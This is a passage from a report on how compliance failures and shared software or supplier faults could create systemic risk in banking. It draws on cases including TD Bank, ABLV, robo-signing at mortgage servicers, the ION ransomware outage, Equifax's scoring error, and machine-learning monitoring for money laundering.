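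FinCEN concluded that TD's failures had caused "actual and material harm to the U.S. financial system". The agency meant that criminals had used the system and investigators had lost information they needed. Payments and lending went on as before, so this harm was not systemic.

### ABLV's ten days

FinCEN accused ABLV's executives, shareholders and employees of having made money laundering "a pillar of the bank's business practices", and of handling transactions for parties linked to North Korea's weapons programmes. ABLV denied the accusations. Although faulty automation did not cause the bank's failure, the case shows how an official finding about compliance can cause a liquidity crisis, in which a bank runs out of money it can pay out immediately, whatever its other assets are worth.

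ABLV had about €3.6 billion of assets and served mostly foreign customers, many of them companies from the former Soviet Union that held and moved dollars. A bank outside the US usually makes dollar payments through a correspondent bank that has access to the US payment system. FinCEN's notice of February 2018 put ABLV's access to correspondent banks at risk. Under section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, FinCEN can name a foreign bank as a "primary money laundering concern" and forbid US banks to keep correspondent accounts for it.

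The crisis ran as follows:

1. On Tuesday 13 February, FinCEN published its finding and proposed to cut ABLV off from correspondent accounts in the US. This was only a proposal, and the public had 60 days to comment.
2. Over the next few days, ABLV lost the ability to make payments in dollars. Customers withdrew about €600 million, more than a fifth of the bank's deposits.
3. On Sunday 18 February, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervised ABLV directly, told the Latvian regulator to stop the bank's payments to its creditors. The freeze took effect by the next morning, so depositors could no longer withdraw their money.
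4. During the following week, ABLV tried to raise cash, and Latvia's central bank gave it emergency loans against securities.
5. On Friday 23 February, the ECB determined that ABLV was "failing or likely to fail", the legal test for closing or rescuing a bank. The Single Resolution Board, the EU authority that deals with failing banks, decided not to rescue it. On 26 February, ABLV's shareholders voted to liquidate the bank.

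The ECB based its decision on ABLV's shortage of cash, not on money laundering or a shortage of capital. It found that the bank did not have enough on hand to survive the withdrawals it could expect once the freeze ended, before Latvia's deposit guarantee fund began to pay out. ABLV said its assets were enough to repay everyone. Even if that was true, it needed cash within days, and losing its dollar payments made cash harder to raise, because a bank selling a dollar bond needs somewhere to receive the dollars. The central bank could lend ABLV euros but could not make a correspondent bank handle its payments.

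FinCEN's proposal had no legal force during those ten days, and its comment period still had more than seven weeks to run when the ECB made its decision. Correspondents had good reason to act on the proposal anyway, and they did. A correspondent earns modest fees from a bank of ABLV's size and could face an enormous penalty for handling its payments after such a warning. Depositors could foresee the consequences just as quickly.

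### Why one bank survived and the other did not

TD Bank was roughly eighty times ABLV's size, but size alone would not have protected it from losing access to dollars. It never faced that loss because it is a US bank with its own access to the US payment system, so no foreign correspondent could cut it off. TD could still pay its customers after FinCEN fined it and imposed a monitor.

The two banks also had different kinds of depositors. TD had more than 10 million US customers, and the federal deposit guarantee covered the full balances of many of them. Poor monitoring of cheques gives a household whose wages are paid into TD little reason to move its account. Many of ABLV's customers had far more than the €100,000 that Latvia guaranteed, and the guarantee covered only about €480 million of the bank's deposits. Once the dollar payments stopped, uninsured customers had reason to leave immediately,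 because they could lose money and many had chosen the bank for its ability to move dollars.

The authorities also chose measures with very different effects. US agencies negotiated with TD and announced the fines, the cap and the repair plan together, so investors learned the full extent of the penalties and how the bank would fix its problems on the same day. FinCEN announced its finding against ABLV without an agreed plan for keeping the bank open. That may have been deliberate, since an agency has little reason to keep a bank open if it believes the bank's business is money laundering.

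The choice was also easier because ABLV's closure put few others at risk. The Single Resolution Board judged that ABLV provided no services critical to the economy and had few links to other financial institutions, so its failure was unlikely to seriously harm financial stability. Latvia's other banks stayed open. A compliance finding can destroy a bank within days, but the damage didn't spread through the system in either of these cases.

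### If several banks faced such findings together

Neither case involved a fault that several banks shared, so the effects of a shared fault have to be inferred. If five banks of TD's size discovered that the same monitoring product had missed the same payments for years, and regulators treated each of them as they treated TD, none would lose access to dollars, and their depositors would probably stay. But asset caps would prevent banks with more than $2 trillion of assets between them from growing. When only TD was capped, a company it turned away could go to a competitor, but if five banks were capped, that competitor might be one of them. This would matter most in a panic, when depositors leave weaker banks and stronger ones need room to take their deposits.

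TD's experience suggests that banks would compete fiercely for investigators. The bank almost doubled its anti-money-laundering workforce in the six months to May 2024. FinCEN also required it to pay for a look-back review covering transactions from 2018 onwards, with a final report due by April 2027. Five such reviews at once would probably each take much longer. AI could shorten the work, provided the reviewers' tool did not miss the same kinds of transactions as the original product.

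Smaller banks that depend on correspondent banks would be in more danger. After a finding against one of them, a correspondent might ask which other banks used the same product and drop them all, because investigating each would cost more than the business was worth. Uninsured depositors who saw the supplier's customer list could also start runs at those banks before anyone had examined them.

But ABLV's case probably makes that danger look greater than it is, because FinCEN accused the bank of laundering money on purpose. Twenty banks with the same software error would look careless rather than criminal, and their correspondent banks might well give them time to fix it. They would be less likely to do so if some of the banks had known about the error and done nothing, as TD had with its own failures.

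Authorities would have strong reasons to soften the sanctions in such a case, and they already have some of the tools to do so. The OCC's order allows it to suspend TD's cap temporarily in "unusual circumstances". In April 2020, the Federal Reserve relaxed a similar cap on Wells Fargo so that the bank could lend more to small businesses during the pandemic. Prosecutors can also choose which charges to bring. TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy, while its holding company pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an adequate programme and to file accurate reports. If the bank had pleaded guilty to money laundering itself, rather than conspiracy, the law would have required the OCC to start proceedings to end its charter. The conspiracy plea avoided that requirement, whatever the prosecutors' reasons.

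If several banks were at fault, regulators could announce the findings and the repair plan together, stagger the deadlines, and tell correspondent banks in advance which payments they can safely keep handling. They might also keep the fault confidential until the banks had fixed it. For any of these choices, they would have to judge how far the problem could spread, as US officials did in 2010 when several large mortgage servicers turned out to have the same kind of faulty paperwork.

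Banks that expect leniency have less reason to avoid a product that everyone else uses. In 2007, the economists Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer described a similar problem with bank rescues, which they called "too many to fail". A government that would let one bank fail may feel obliged to rescue many that fail together, which gives banks a reason to take the same risks as their competitors. The incentive would be weaker for compliance software, since banks choose products mainly for price and performance. But a compliance manager may already feel safer with the market leader, and a record of leniency toward shared faults would strengthen that preference.

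Regulators can reduce a fine, suspend a cap or delay an announcement, but they can't force a correspondent bank to keep a customer or an uninsured depositor to leave money in a bank. Softer penalties would therefore help banks like ABLV only if they came before or with the first news of the fault.

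## Robo-signing: human sign-off without review at US mortgage servicers

In the autumn of 2010, it emerged that employees of several large US mortgage companies had signed thousands of sworn court statements about loans they had not looked at. People called this robo-signing, although the signers were human. The law required someone who knew the facts to vouch for each case, but at most of the largest companies the checking had become a formality. Officials then had to judge whether the faulty paperwork could set off another financial crisis. They also ordered a case-by-case search for the borrowers it had harmed, but abandoned most of it because it was too slow and expensive.

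### What the signers swore to

A mortgage servicer collects payments for whoever owns the loan and, if the borrower stops paying, starts the foreclosure that allows the lender to take and sell the home. In 22 states, the lender has to prove its case to a judge. It usually relies on an affidavit of indebtedness, a sworn statement of who owns the loan, whether the borrower is in default, and how much the borrower owes in principal, interest, penalties and fees. Courts often order a foreclosure based on this document, without hearing a witness.

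The signer must therefore know the facts personally, which in practice means checking the loan records. Without that knowledge the statement is hearsay, and a court generally can't accept it even if every figure is right. Wrong figures can also cost the borrower money, because a lender may pursue the borrower for any part of the stated debt that the foreclosure sale doesn't cover.

Servicing was mostly routine administration until the housing market collapsed. By the end of 2010, 2.4 million of the country's 54 million first mortgages were in foreclosure, and the busiest servicers were handling more than 25,000 foreclosure actions a month. They passed much of the work to outside contractors, nicknamed "foreclosure mills", that had strong incentives to move cases quickly. In August 2010, Fannie Mae, the government-backed mortgage company, told servicers that it might charge them for delays.

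Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the servicer GMAC Mortgage, testified in June 2010 that he signed 400 documents a day, or one every 72 seconds over an eight-hour day without breaks. He had signed at least some affidavits without reading them and without a notary present, and he testified that this followed company policy. The Congressional Oversight Panel's *Examining the Consequences of Mortgage Irregularities for Financial Stability and Foreclosure Mitigation* (2010) describes his testimony and similar accounts from other servicers, where employees also signed hundreds of documents a day.

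GMAC already knew that its signing was a problem because a Florida court had reprimanded it over similar affidavits in 2006. In September 2010, a judge in Maine found that it had continued the practice anyway.

### What examiners found at 14 servicers

In late 2010, federal banking agencies sent examiners to 14 servicers that together handled more than two thirds of the market. The examiners interviewed staff and reviewed the servicers' self-assessments and about 2,800 foreclosure files. The *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (Federal Reserve, OCC and Office of Thrift Supervision, 2011) reports that most of the servicers had set up their signing to be fast, without making sure that signers had checked the documents or knew what they were swearing to. Some documents stated that the signer had taken an oath when nobody had administered one. Most servicers had too few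 staff or had recently hired inexperienced ones.

At some servicers, the sums in the affidavits did not match the servicer's own records. The differences were typically under $500, and nearly half disadvantaged the borrower. Quality control and internal audit were weak at all 14 servicers, and the few audits they carried out missed the basic faults in the process.

Several servicers also used the same outside suppliers. Lender Processing Services (LPS) sold foreclosure support across the industry, and two of its subsidiaries, DocX and LPS Default Solutions, signed documents on servicers' behalf. Examiners found that employees of such suppliers, like the servicers' own staff, signed affidavits without checking them, and in a few cases had no authority to sign. The examiners found no evidence that any servicer had audited this work. Some servicers relied on these suppliers to supervise their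 law firms. All 14 servicers used MERS, an electronic registry that tracks who owns and services each loan, and none oversaw it properly.

These suppliers spread some of the bad practice, but servicers' own employees did the same thing. The servicers had more foreclosures than their staff could process, and they arrived at the same bad solution, so buying from different suppliers would not have protected them.

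However, the examiners found that the borrowers whose files they read were seriously behind on their payments, and that the servicers generally held the original loan documents and had the right to foreclose. A small number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy, was covered by a law that protects military personnel, or had obtained a trial reduction in payments. The examiners did not analyse full payment histories, and they warned that their sample was too small to estimate how many foreclosures were wrong.

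### The Congressional Oversight Panel's worst case

None of these findings was available when the Panel published its assessment on 16 November 2010. The banks maintained that a few employees had skipped a formality and that the facts in the affidavits were correct. If so, they could replace the affidavits and continue foreclosing. Bank of America suspended foreclosure sales in all 50 states on 8 October and announced ten days later that it had finished its review in 23 of them and would resubmit 102,000 affidavits. It later reportedly found errors in 10 to 25 of the first several hundred cases it examined.

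Academics and homeowners' advocates feared a much worse problem, that servicers were swearing to false statements because the loans had never been properly transferred. Banks had pooled many of the mortgages from the housing boom, sold them to trusts, and sold investors securities backed by the payments. For a trust to own a loan, both the mortgage and the borrower's promissory note had to be transferred correctly at least three times. If they had not been, the trusts might not own the loans. They would then be unable to foreclose, investors could demand their money back from the banks, and homebuyers could not be sure that sellers owned their houses. In an extreme case, legal challenges to MERS could also have called 33 million mortgages into question.

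The Panel noted that its worst case assumed "a systemic breakdown in documentation standards", and it did not estimate what that case would cost. It gave figures only for milder problems. Analysts expected a delay in foreclosures to cost the industry between $1.5 billion and $10 billion. One analyst assumed that each month of delay would cost $1,000 for each of about 2 million homes in foreclosure, or $6 billion over three months.

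The Panel's largest estimate was that banks would lose $52 billion on loans they might have to buy back because they had misdescribed them to investors, for instance by overstating a borrower's income. These losses had little to do with robo-signing. The Panel averaged several analysts' forecasts and estimated that $882 billion would go bad out of the $5 trillion of loans that banks had sold between 2005 and 2008. Investors would ask the banks to take back $240 billion and succeed with $103 billion, and the banks would lose half of that. The four largest banks, which would bear most of the loss, had already spent or set aside $21.3 billion.

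The same figures give a rough worst case. If missing paperwork had let investors return all $882 billion of bad loans, a 50% loss would have cost the banks about $441 billion. The four largest banks had about $549 billion of equity between them. The danger therefore depended almost entirely on whether the unchecked facts were true, which nobody knew in November 2010.

The Treasury said it saw no sign of a threat to the financial system. The Panel called that premature and asked regulators to run new stress tests. The Treasury turned out to be right about the outcome, but the Panel had the better argument at the time, because the affidavits were supposed to be the evidence that the loans were in order. Once the affidavits could no longer be trusted, officials had to send people to look at the files.

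By April 2011, examiners had reviewed a sample of 2,800 files and found that, with limited exceptions, the notes and mortgages had been transferred properly. If one file in a hundred had a broken chain of ownership, a random sample of that size would contain about 28 of them. The examiners' sample was not random and included files chosen because of complaints, so it can't give a precise rate, but it is still good evidence against a general breakdown. Examiners also found that some law firms had sworn that a note was lost when the servicer still had it. The Panel had cited more than 1,700 lost-note affidavits from one Florida county, and some of those may have been false in the same way.

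In February 2012, the federal government and 49 state attorneys general settled with the five largest servicers: Ally (the parent of GMAC), Bank of America, Citibank, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo. The servicers agreed to provide about $25 billion, most of it in relief to borrowers, and to follow new standards for preparing foreclosure documents under an independent monitor. The other four banks absorbed the cost, but Ally's mortgage subsidiary filed for bankruptcy that May. The subsidiary had also been one of the biggest lenders of risky mortgages before the crash, so robo-signing is unlikely to have been the main reason.

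### The Independent Foreclosure Review

The agencies' orders of April 2011 also required each servicer to hire an independent consultant to re-examine its foreclosures from 2009 and 2010, and to compensate anyone its errors had harmed financially. The orders eventually covered 16 servicers and about 4.4 million borrowers. Consultants were to read samples of files, all the files in certain high-risk groups, and the file of any borrower who asked for a review. By December 2012, they had more than 800,000 loans to review.

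*Foreclosure Review* (2013), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains why the review was so hard. A file could run to more than 2,000 pages, and a full review could take 50 hours, about 2,500 times as long as Stephan had for each document. Reviewers had to apply state foreclosure laws, federal laws, and the rules of many schemes for reducing payments. Each consultant wrote its own list of questions for reviewers. One list had about 2,600 questions and another had 16,000. Regulators issued 29 pieces of joint guidance during the work and extended the deadline for borrowers' requests three times.

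The consultants had charged $1.7 billion by August 2012 and expected to need at least $2 billion more. According to GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014), those working for the servicers that settled first had finished only about 14% of their files. They had found financial harm in 6.5% of the completed reviews, but the rate ranged from zero at two servicers to 23.9% at another. At one of the two servicers with a rate of zero, the consultant had finished only 1.6% of the files. The consultants' methods differed so much, and they had completed so few reviews, that nobody could tell how much of the variation came from the servicers and how much from the consultants.

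The 6.5% rate is hard to compare with the few improper foreclosures that examiners had found in 2010, because the consultants were looking for a wider range of harm, including excessive fees and mishandled requests for lower payments, and many of their files came from borrowers who had complained. But the rate suggests that the servicers were too quick to insist that their mistakes were mere formalities.

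The OCC used the rate to estimate that harmed borrowers would receive about $1.2 billion. Finishing the review would have meant paying consultants at least $3.7 billion, about three times as much, and would have taken at least another one to two years.

From January 2013, regulators ended the review at every servicer except OneWest, which had about 192,000 eligible borrowers. Fifteen servicers agreed to pay a total of $3.9 billion in cash to all eligible borrowers, harmed or not, and to provide $6 billion of help to avoid foreclosures. Most of the servicers that GAO interviewed expected to meet the foreclosure-help obligation through help they were already giving. For nearly all the servicers, each payment depended on which of 11 categories the borrower fell into. Payments ranged from $300 to $125,000 and averaged just under $900.

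This was a reasonable deal for borrowers as a group. Most had received their money by the end of 2013, and the total was more than three times what the OCC estimated they would have received through the review. GAO calculated that even if every servicer had matched the worst reported error rate, compensation would have totaled $3.7 billion. But a borrower overcharged in some unusual way could receive the same payment as one the servicer had treated correctly, and would never learn what had gone wrong.

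The look-backs at Commonwealth Bank and Starling were much easier than the foreclosure review because software could rerun a fixed test on the old records. Reviewers of foreclosure files had to judge what a servicer should have done for each borrower, often without a clear record linking the affidavit to the servicer's data. A look-back at badly investigated money-laundering alerts would be difficult for the same reasons. AI could now read a 2,000-page file far more cheaply than a consultant, but regulators would still have to agree on which questions to ask. A bank that expects to correct its software's mistakes later therefore needs to record what information the software had and why a reviewer approved its output.

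### How far the comparison with automated compliance holds

Robo-signing shows what workload and deadlines can do to human review. It is weak evidence about automation bias, because the signers were not deferring to a machine. Stephan knew that he hadn't read the documents, and his employer's procedures allowed for it. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Foreclosure Review* describes "a pattern of misconduct and negligence", and a bank that trusts a good monitoring model in good faith is in a different position. The mass signing was also easy to detect. A manager who divided Stephan's working day by his output would have known that he couldn't be checking anything, and similar tests for rubber-stamping would work on people who approve a machine's decisions.

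The case is more directly relevant to the second step from a software fault to systemic risk, in which thin review fails to catch the fault. In the twenty-bank example, each bank's reviewers had their own chance of noticing a shared error. At the mortgage servicers, the same wave of defaults overwhelmed reviewers at many competing companies at once. Compliance teams could face the same problem if major new sanctions or a surge in fraud multiplied every bank's alerts in the same month. Review would then be weakest across the industry just when the software was handling new kinds of cases.

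Robo-signing did not bring down the financial system, mainly because most of the borrowers were in default and most of the loans had been transferred properly. The signatures added almost no protection, but the information in the signed documents was usually accurate enough. A bank that uses human approval to guard against errors in its information can't count on that information being accurate.

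Homeowners fighting foreclosure also had a strong reason to question the signers, and the courts let them do so under oath. Their questioning revealed that Stephan was signing 400 documents a day. When a financial institution misses money laundering, no opposing party has a similar reason and opportunity to question its staff.

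## When many institutions depend on one supplier: ION and Equifax

The mortgage servicers mostly adopted the same bad practice independently, but a shared supplier can also make many firms fail together, either because its service stops or because it sends them all wrong information. In January 2023, ransomware shut down ION software that dozens of financial firms used to process derivatives trades, and the firms knew within hours that something was wrong. In March 2022, the credit bureau Equifax began sending lenders wrong credit scores, and the lenders heard about it about two months later.

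### The ION outage

ION Cleared Derivatives, a subsidiary of ION Markets, sold software for managing and executing orders and processing the resulting trades. Many of its customers were brokers in futures and similar contracts. After each trade, a broker has to assign it to the right client, update the client's position, and collect enough margin, the deposit that covers possible losses. The broker also has to post margin to a clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees the trades.

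At the end of January 2023, ransomware infected ION's servers, and the affected services went offline. Some clients needed hours to confirm the cause, according to Risk.net's *After a hack, loose lips won’t sink chips*, which criticised ION for disclosing so little. Insurance Journal's *The Hack That Upended Derivatives Trading Spurs Calls for Action* (2023) reported that firms used to clearing hundreds of billions of dollars in trades a day had to process trades by hand. The attack, suspected to be the work of the Russian ransomware gang LockBit, hit 42 of ION's clients.

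Brokers could process trades by hand, though slowly, because the exchanges and clearing houses were still running and kept their own records. Staff could take the day's trades from those records and work out which client each belonged to.

The attack delayed regulatory reports. Brokers send the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, a daily report on clients with large positions. In its first statement on the attack, the CFTC acknowledged that some firms did not have enough information to complete these reports, and said it expected required data to be late until firms had resolved their trading problems. A client's position at the end of each day is the previous day's position plus purchases and minus sales, so a broker that had not finished assigning Tuesday's trades would get Wednesday's positions wrong as well.

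The CFTC compiles these data into the weekly Commitments of Traders report, which shows how different groups of traders are positioned. It normally appears on a Friday with figures for the previous Tuesday. The CFTC held back the report due on 3 February because its data were incomplete. By the time of its next statement, the CFTC considered the effects at ION to be under control, but firms were still struggling to send accurate figures. On 16 February, the CFTC (2023) postponed publication again and planned to restart on 24 February with the report that had been due on 3 February. On 17 March, it skipped that week's report to check the new data, according to the notice in Mondo Visione's *Commitments Of Traders Report* (2023). The CFTC's public data were therefore behind schedule for at least six weeks after an attack that stopped ION's services for days.

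The CFTC could hold back its report because it knew that data were missing. Even so, the attack appears to have distorted at least one published figure, the number of outstanding contracts on a Dow Jones real estate index in the report for 31 January, according to the notices collected in CSI's *CFTC Commitments of Traders Delays* (2023). The CFTC confirmed that the large traders' positions were accurate.

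The backlog also overlapped with a banking crisis. Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March, and a week later the public still had no current report on traders' positions in US futures markets. There is no sign that this made the crisis worse, and CFTC staff presumably had newer data than they could publish. But the overlap shows how easily a reporting failure can last into a period when people need the figures.

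The Futures Industry Association (FIA), the trade body for these markets, reviewed the episode with the CFTC in March. Its chief executive, Walt Lukken, credited regulators with relaxing some reporting requirements, which the FIA thought had reduced stress "without adding risk to the markets". The FIA is not neutral, because its members benefited, but its view is plausible, since a trade can settle without being reported. The FIA also set up a task force to study the industry's response, its safeguards around suppliers, and how firms should reconnect to a supplier after an attack. That September, the task force recommended a standing industry committee to coordinate the response to future incidents.

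### Equifax's fixed date

Lenders buy credit scores to estimate whether borrowers will repay, which is not a compliance task. The Equifax case is still relevant because wrong values from one source entered many firms' automated decisions. The same could happen with a faulty database of sanctioned people or company owners.

Equifax is one of the three national credit bureaus in the US. Its software turns a person's borrowing record into "attributes", such as the age of the oldest account or the number of credit applications in the past month, and a scoring model combines these into a score. Many attributes depend on the current date. On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that ran scoring models, and some of the models started using a fixed date instead, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement with the company.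 The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025) found that Equifax had put test code into a live system.

Suppose the fixed date was a year too early. A credit card opened ten years ago would count as nine years old, which tends to lower a score. A loan application made last week might not count, which tends to raise the score. Someone with a long and uneventful credit history might get the same score as with the correct date.

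The scoring models worked as designed. Equifax also sold some of the incorrect attributes directly, so a lender could get a wrong score from a model unconnected to Equifax. Using different models would not have protected lenders that all relied on the same incorrect attributes.

Equifax told Fannie Mae (2022) that the error might have affected about 12% of the scores based on its data in those weeks. According to Equifax's own analysis, cited by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, and 139,000 of them received scores at least 25 points too low. On FICO scores, the most common kind, which generally run from 300 to 850, a 25-point difference can be enough to change an interest rate or turn an approval into a refusal. In August 2022, Equifax (2022) had said that fewer than 300,000 people's scores shifted by 25 points or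 more, without separating rises from falls. If the two counts cover the same people, up to about 160,000 had scores at least 25 points too high.

These figures may be too low. Pennsylvania found that Equifax's count for the state left out "soft" inquiries, which do not appear on a person's credit report.

Equifax opened an investigation on 22 March, five days after the change. Neither Pennsylvania's settlement nor the Bureau's order explains what prompted it, and in a letter that August three members of Congress were still asking how Equifax had found the errors. Equifax kept sending out wrong scores while it investigated. It fixed part of the fault on 6 April and the rest on 8 April. Lenders received their first notice around 20 May, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores*.

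In the twenty-bank example, an advantage of sharing a system was that any bank could warn the others if it found a fault. Equifax was better placed than any lender to warn everyone, but it took six weeks after repairing the code to do so. It may have needed some of that time to work out whose scores were wrong, but it could have told lenders earlier that a problem existed.

### Why lenders could easily miss the error

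The letter to Equifax from Senator Warren's office (2022) cited a press report that one big bank had received wrong credit scores for 18% of its applicants, with an average error of 8 points. Even if every error had been in the same direction, the bank's average score would have moved by less than 1.5 points (0.18 × 8). A new advertising campaign could easily have moved it more. A loan officer who opened a single application would have seen a plausible score.

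Applicants could not have found the mistake by checking their credit reports either, because the information in the reports was correct and only the calculations based on it were wrong.

To catch the error, a lender would have had to compare Equifax's output with something else. With the full credit report, it could have calculated the age of an applicant's oldest account and checked it against Equifax's attribute. If it bought scores from two bureaus for the same people, it could have tracked the average gap between them, which depends much less on who applies that week. But lenders pay a credit bureau partly to avoid doing such calculations.

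Equifax trusted one of its own suppliers in much the same way. Until February 2023, when a consumer disputed a bankruptcy record, Equifax generally asked its public-records supplier to search again and accepted the result. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that Equifax did not meaningfully audit or test the supplier's data. Its procedures did not include checking the federal courts' own online records, which are cheap to search, even when the consumer had sent documents that contradicted the supplier. A repeat search could correct a random slip, but it was likely to reproduce any error in the supplier's data or search method.

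In January 2025, the Bureau ordered Equifax to pay a $15 million penalty for years of poor dispute handling and for the wrong scores. Equifax neither admitted nor denied the findings. For disputed bankruptcies, the order required the company to check public records and to audit its suppliers every two years.

The order also required Equifax to review any system change that it could reasonably expect to materially affect consumers' files or reports, and to monitor the results of every change after launch. The monitoring probably protects better against this kind of fault because, as with Commonwealth Bank's new transaction code, a review happens only if someone foresees the effect. Equifax presumably did not expect test code to change people's credit scores.

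The error has cost Equifax much more in private litigation. On 17 August 2026, a federal court gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement covering about 4 million people whose scores or attributes were wrong by any amount, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). That is about $25 each before legal fees, but only people who file a claim will be paid. Equifax denies wrongdoing. The final hearing is scheduled for 22 January 2027, according to Kiplinger.

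### Why neither became a systemic crisis

Equifax's error did limited damage to lenders because most of the incorrect scores were off by only a few points, and some were too high while others were too low. So lenders as a group had no reason to cut off credit or to lend much more than usual.

Mortgage lenders had further protection because they normally look at scores from all three bureaus (The Real Deal, 2022). For a single borrower, they typically use the middle score. Suppose a borrower's correct scores are 690, 700 and 710, so the lender uses 700. If one bureau's score is 25 points too low, the middle score either stays at 700 or drops to 690, so the borrower loses at most 10 points. This protection works only if the other two bureaus do not make the same mistake, and a car lender that buys scores from Equifax alone does not have it.

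Fannie Mae also stopped the error from turning into a dispute over who should bear the losses. It buys mortgages from lenders and can demand that they buy back loans with faulty information, a risk that worried officials during the robo-signing affair. In June 2022, Fannie Mae told lenders in *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022) that it would not demand buybacks because of the wrong scores alone, and that they did not have to reassess the loans. It used corrected scores to adjust the prices of the affected loans, which was possible because Equifax still had the correct records and could run the repaired calculation on them. A week later, Hollier reported in *GSEs Update Lenders on Equifax Coding Error* (2022) that the effect on mortgage lenders appeared minimal.

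Borrowers wrongly refused a loan in March could reapply with a corrected score in the summer, but interest rates had risen by then.

The ION attack stayed contained because the exchanges and clearing houses kept running, so trading could continue and the correct records still existed. The US Treasury said at the time that the attack affected only a few smaller and mid-sized firms and posed no systemic risk. Staff at these firms kept up with the essential work by hand, and the CFTC accepted late reports. An attack on a supplier to the largest brokers during a market panic, when trading volumes and margin calls rise sharply, would have been much harder to contain.

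### Manual fallback and independent comparison

An outage tests whether staff can still do the work without the software. How well a bank copes depends largely on how long the task can wait. It could delay opening new accounts for a few days and run its transaction monitoring once the system was back, but sanctions screening cannot wait. A bank that handles a million payments a day would need about 2,100 clerks working eight-hour days to check them by hand, at one minute per payment. No bank keeps that many in reserve, so every bank that used the supplier would have to stop payments or release them unscreened.

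Manual fallback also requires people who know how to do the work. ION's clients still had staff who knew how to process a trade. A bank that had let most of its investigators go because an AI agent handled the alerts might find it hard to replace them during an outage.

Catching a silent error depends on someone comparing the software's output with an independent source. Even staff who are excellent at working by hand can't help if they don't know the software is wrong. For sanctions screening, the comparison is easy because governments publish their lists, so a bank can check a supplier's copy against the originals. A supplier's judgement that a company is low risk is much harder to check, since there may be no official answer to compare it with.

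Some banks may want a second supplier as a backup. A backup that runs only when the main system fails protects against outages but will not reveal silent errors. To find those, the bank would have to run both systems on at least a sample of the same cases and pay people to investigate the disagreements.

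## Machine learning and AI agents in money-laundering checks

Running two systems side by side requires investigators, who at most banks spend much of their time closing alerts about innocent customers. Machine learning could free some of that time and catch more crime, and HSBC reported both gains from a system it developed with Google. Other evidence is less encouraging. The Dutch bank bunq won a court case over data-driven customer checks, but its regulator later fined it for weak monitoring. A study of large US banking groups found that those investing more in AI had higher losses from fraud, legal trouble and system failures.

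### Why fixed rules flag so many innocent customers

Most false positives occur because launderers are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's million customers launder money, and its rules flag half of them but only 1% of the honest customers. The bank gets alerts about 500 launderers and 9,990 honest customers, so 95% of its alerts are false positives.

Fixed rules are also crude. A rule typically tests one or two things, such as a payment's size and destination, and may apply the same limit to a car dealer and a student. Launderers can guess the common limits and stay below them. Each rule a bank adds to catch a new scheme also produces false positives of its own.

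The best argument for automation is that the existing system is expensive and catches little. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money flowing through the financial system. Banks are only partly to blame, since police and courts have to act on their reports. But TD Bank left whole classes of payments unmonitored partly because it did not want to pay people to review more alerts. A bank that could tell suspicious customers from honest ones more accurately could afford to monitor more payments.

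Software can also find links between accounts that reviewers would probably miss. The FSB draft describes a digital bank that compares the backgrounds of the facial images customers submit. If the same suspicious background appears behind several faces, one person may control all the accounts and use them to move criminal money. A reviewer who saw the images weeks apart would be unlikely to remember the background.

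### How a model scores customers

To train a typical monitoring model, a bank gives it data on many past customers. Each record contains features such as the customer's age, line of business, number of new senders and payments abroad, with a label showing whether staff found the customer suspicious. Training adjusts the model until it tends to give the suspicious customers higher scores than the rest. The bank then regularly scores its current customers and reviews those above a threshold. Unlike a simple rule, the model can learn that eleven new senders in three days are normal for an online shop but odd for a furniture importer.

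The training labels are a weakness because they record what staff decided, not who was laundering money. A launderer whom nobody caught appears in the data as an honest customer, which trains the model to give similar customers low risk scores.

Outlier detection avoids this problem by looking for unusual customers without using labels. One method, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits customers at random values of random features and counts the splits needed to isolate each one. Unusual customers need fewer splits. However, the method can flag somebody who has just inherited a house and miss a laundering scheme that many customers use.

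A bank has to choose a threshold whichever kind of model it uses. The table continues the example of a million customers, with invented figures for a fairly good model and a review time of 20 minutes per alert.

| System | Launderers flagged | Launderers missed | Honest customers flagged | Total alerts | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 500 | 500 | 9,990 | 10,490 | 3,497 |
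| Model, high threshold | 400 | 600 | 999 | 1,399 | 466 |
| Model, medium threshold | 700 | 300 | 4,995 | 5,695 | 1,898 |
| Model, low threshold | 900 | 100 | 29,970 | 30,870 | 10,290 |

At the medium threshold, the model finds 200 more launderers than the rules, with a little over half the work. Lowering the threshold further yields another 200, but adds about 126 alerts for each one.

At the high threshold, the bank cuts its alerts by 87% but misses 100 more launderers than it did with fixed rules. It could truthfully announce the 87% cut, and in real life nobody would know how many launderers it missed. A bank under TD's "flat cost" rule would be tempted to choose this threshold. A fall in alerts is therefore weak evidence that a model works, unless the bank also shows that it finds more crime.

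### HSBC's results with Google

Google Cloud put the system on sale as AML AI in June 2023. It said that HSBC had found two to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity with the system, while alerts fell by more than 60%. If 5 of every 100 old alerts had been worth pursuing, the new system would produce fewer than 40 alerts in their place, 10 to 20 of them worth pursuing. Raising the alert threshold on the same scores could not have increased the number of cases found, so HSBC's new model must have ranked customers better than its old rules did.

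These impressive figures came from the seller and its best-known customer. "Confirmed" meant that the bank's own process had judged the activity suspicious, which is a weaker standard than a conviction and doesn't measure what the system missed. The results are more than three years old and predate current AI agents.

Banks also have little reason to publicize models that disappoint, so published successes like HSBC's probably overstate what a typical bank gains. The FSB draft describes one disappointing model in a large bank's trading business. The bank expected a new machine learning model to beat its existing one, but found in testing that it was not consistently better. The training data did not represent the conditions in which the bank would use the model, so the bank postponed the project and kept the old model.

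### bunq's dispute with the Dutch central bank

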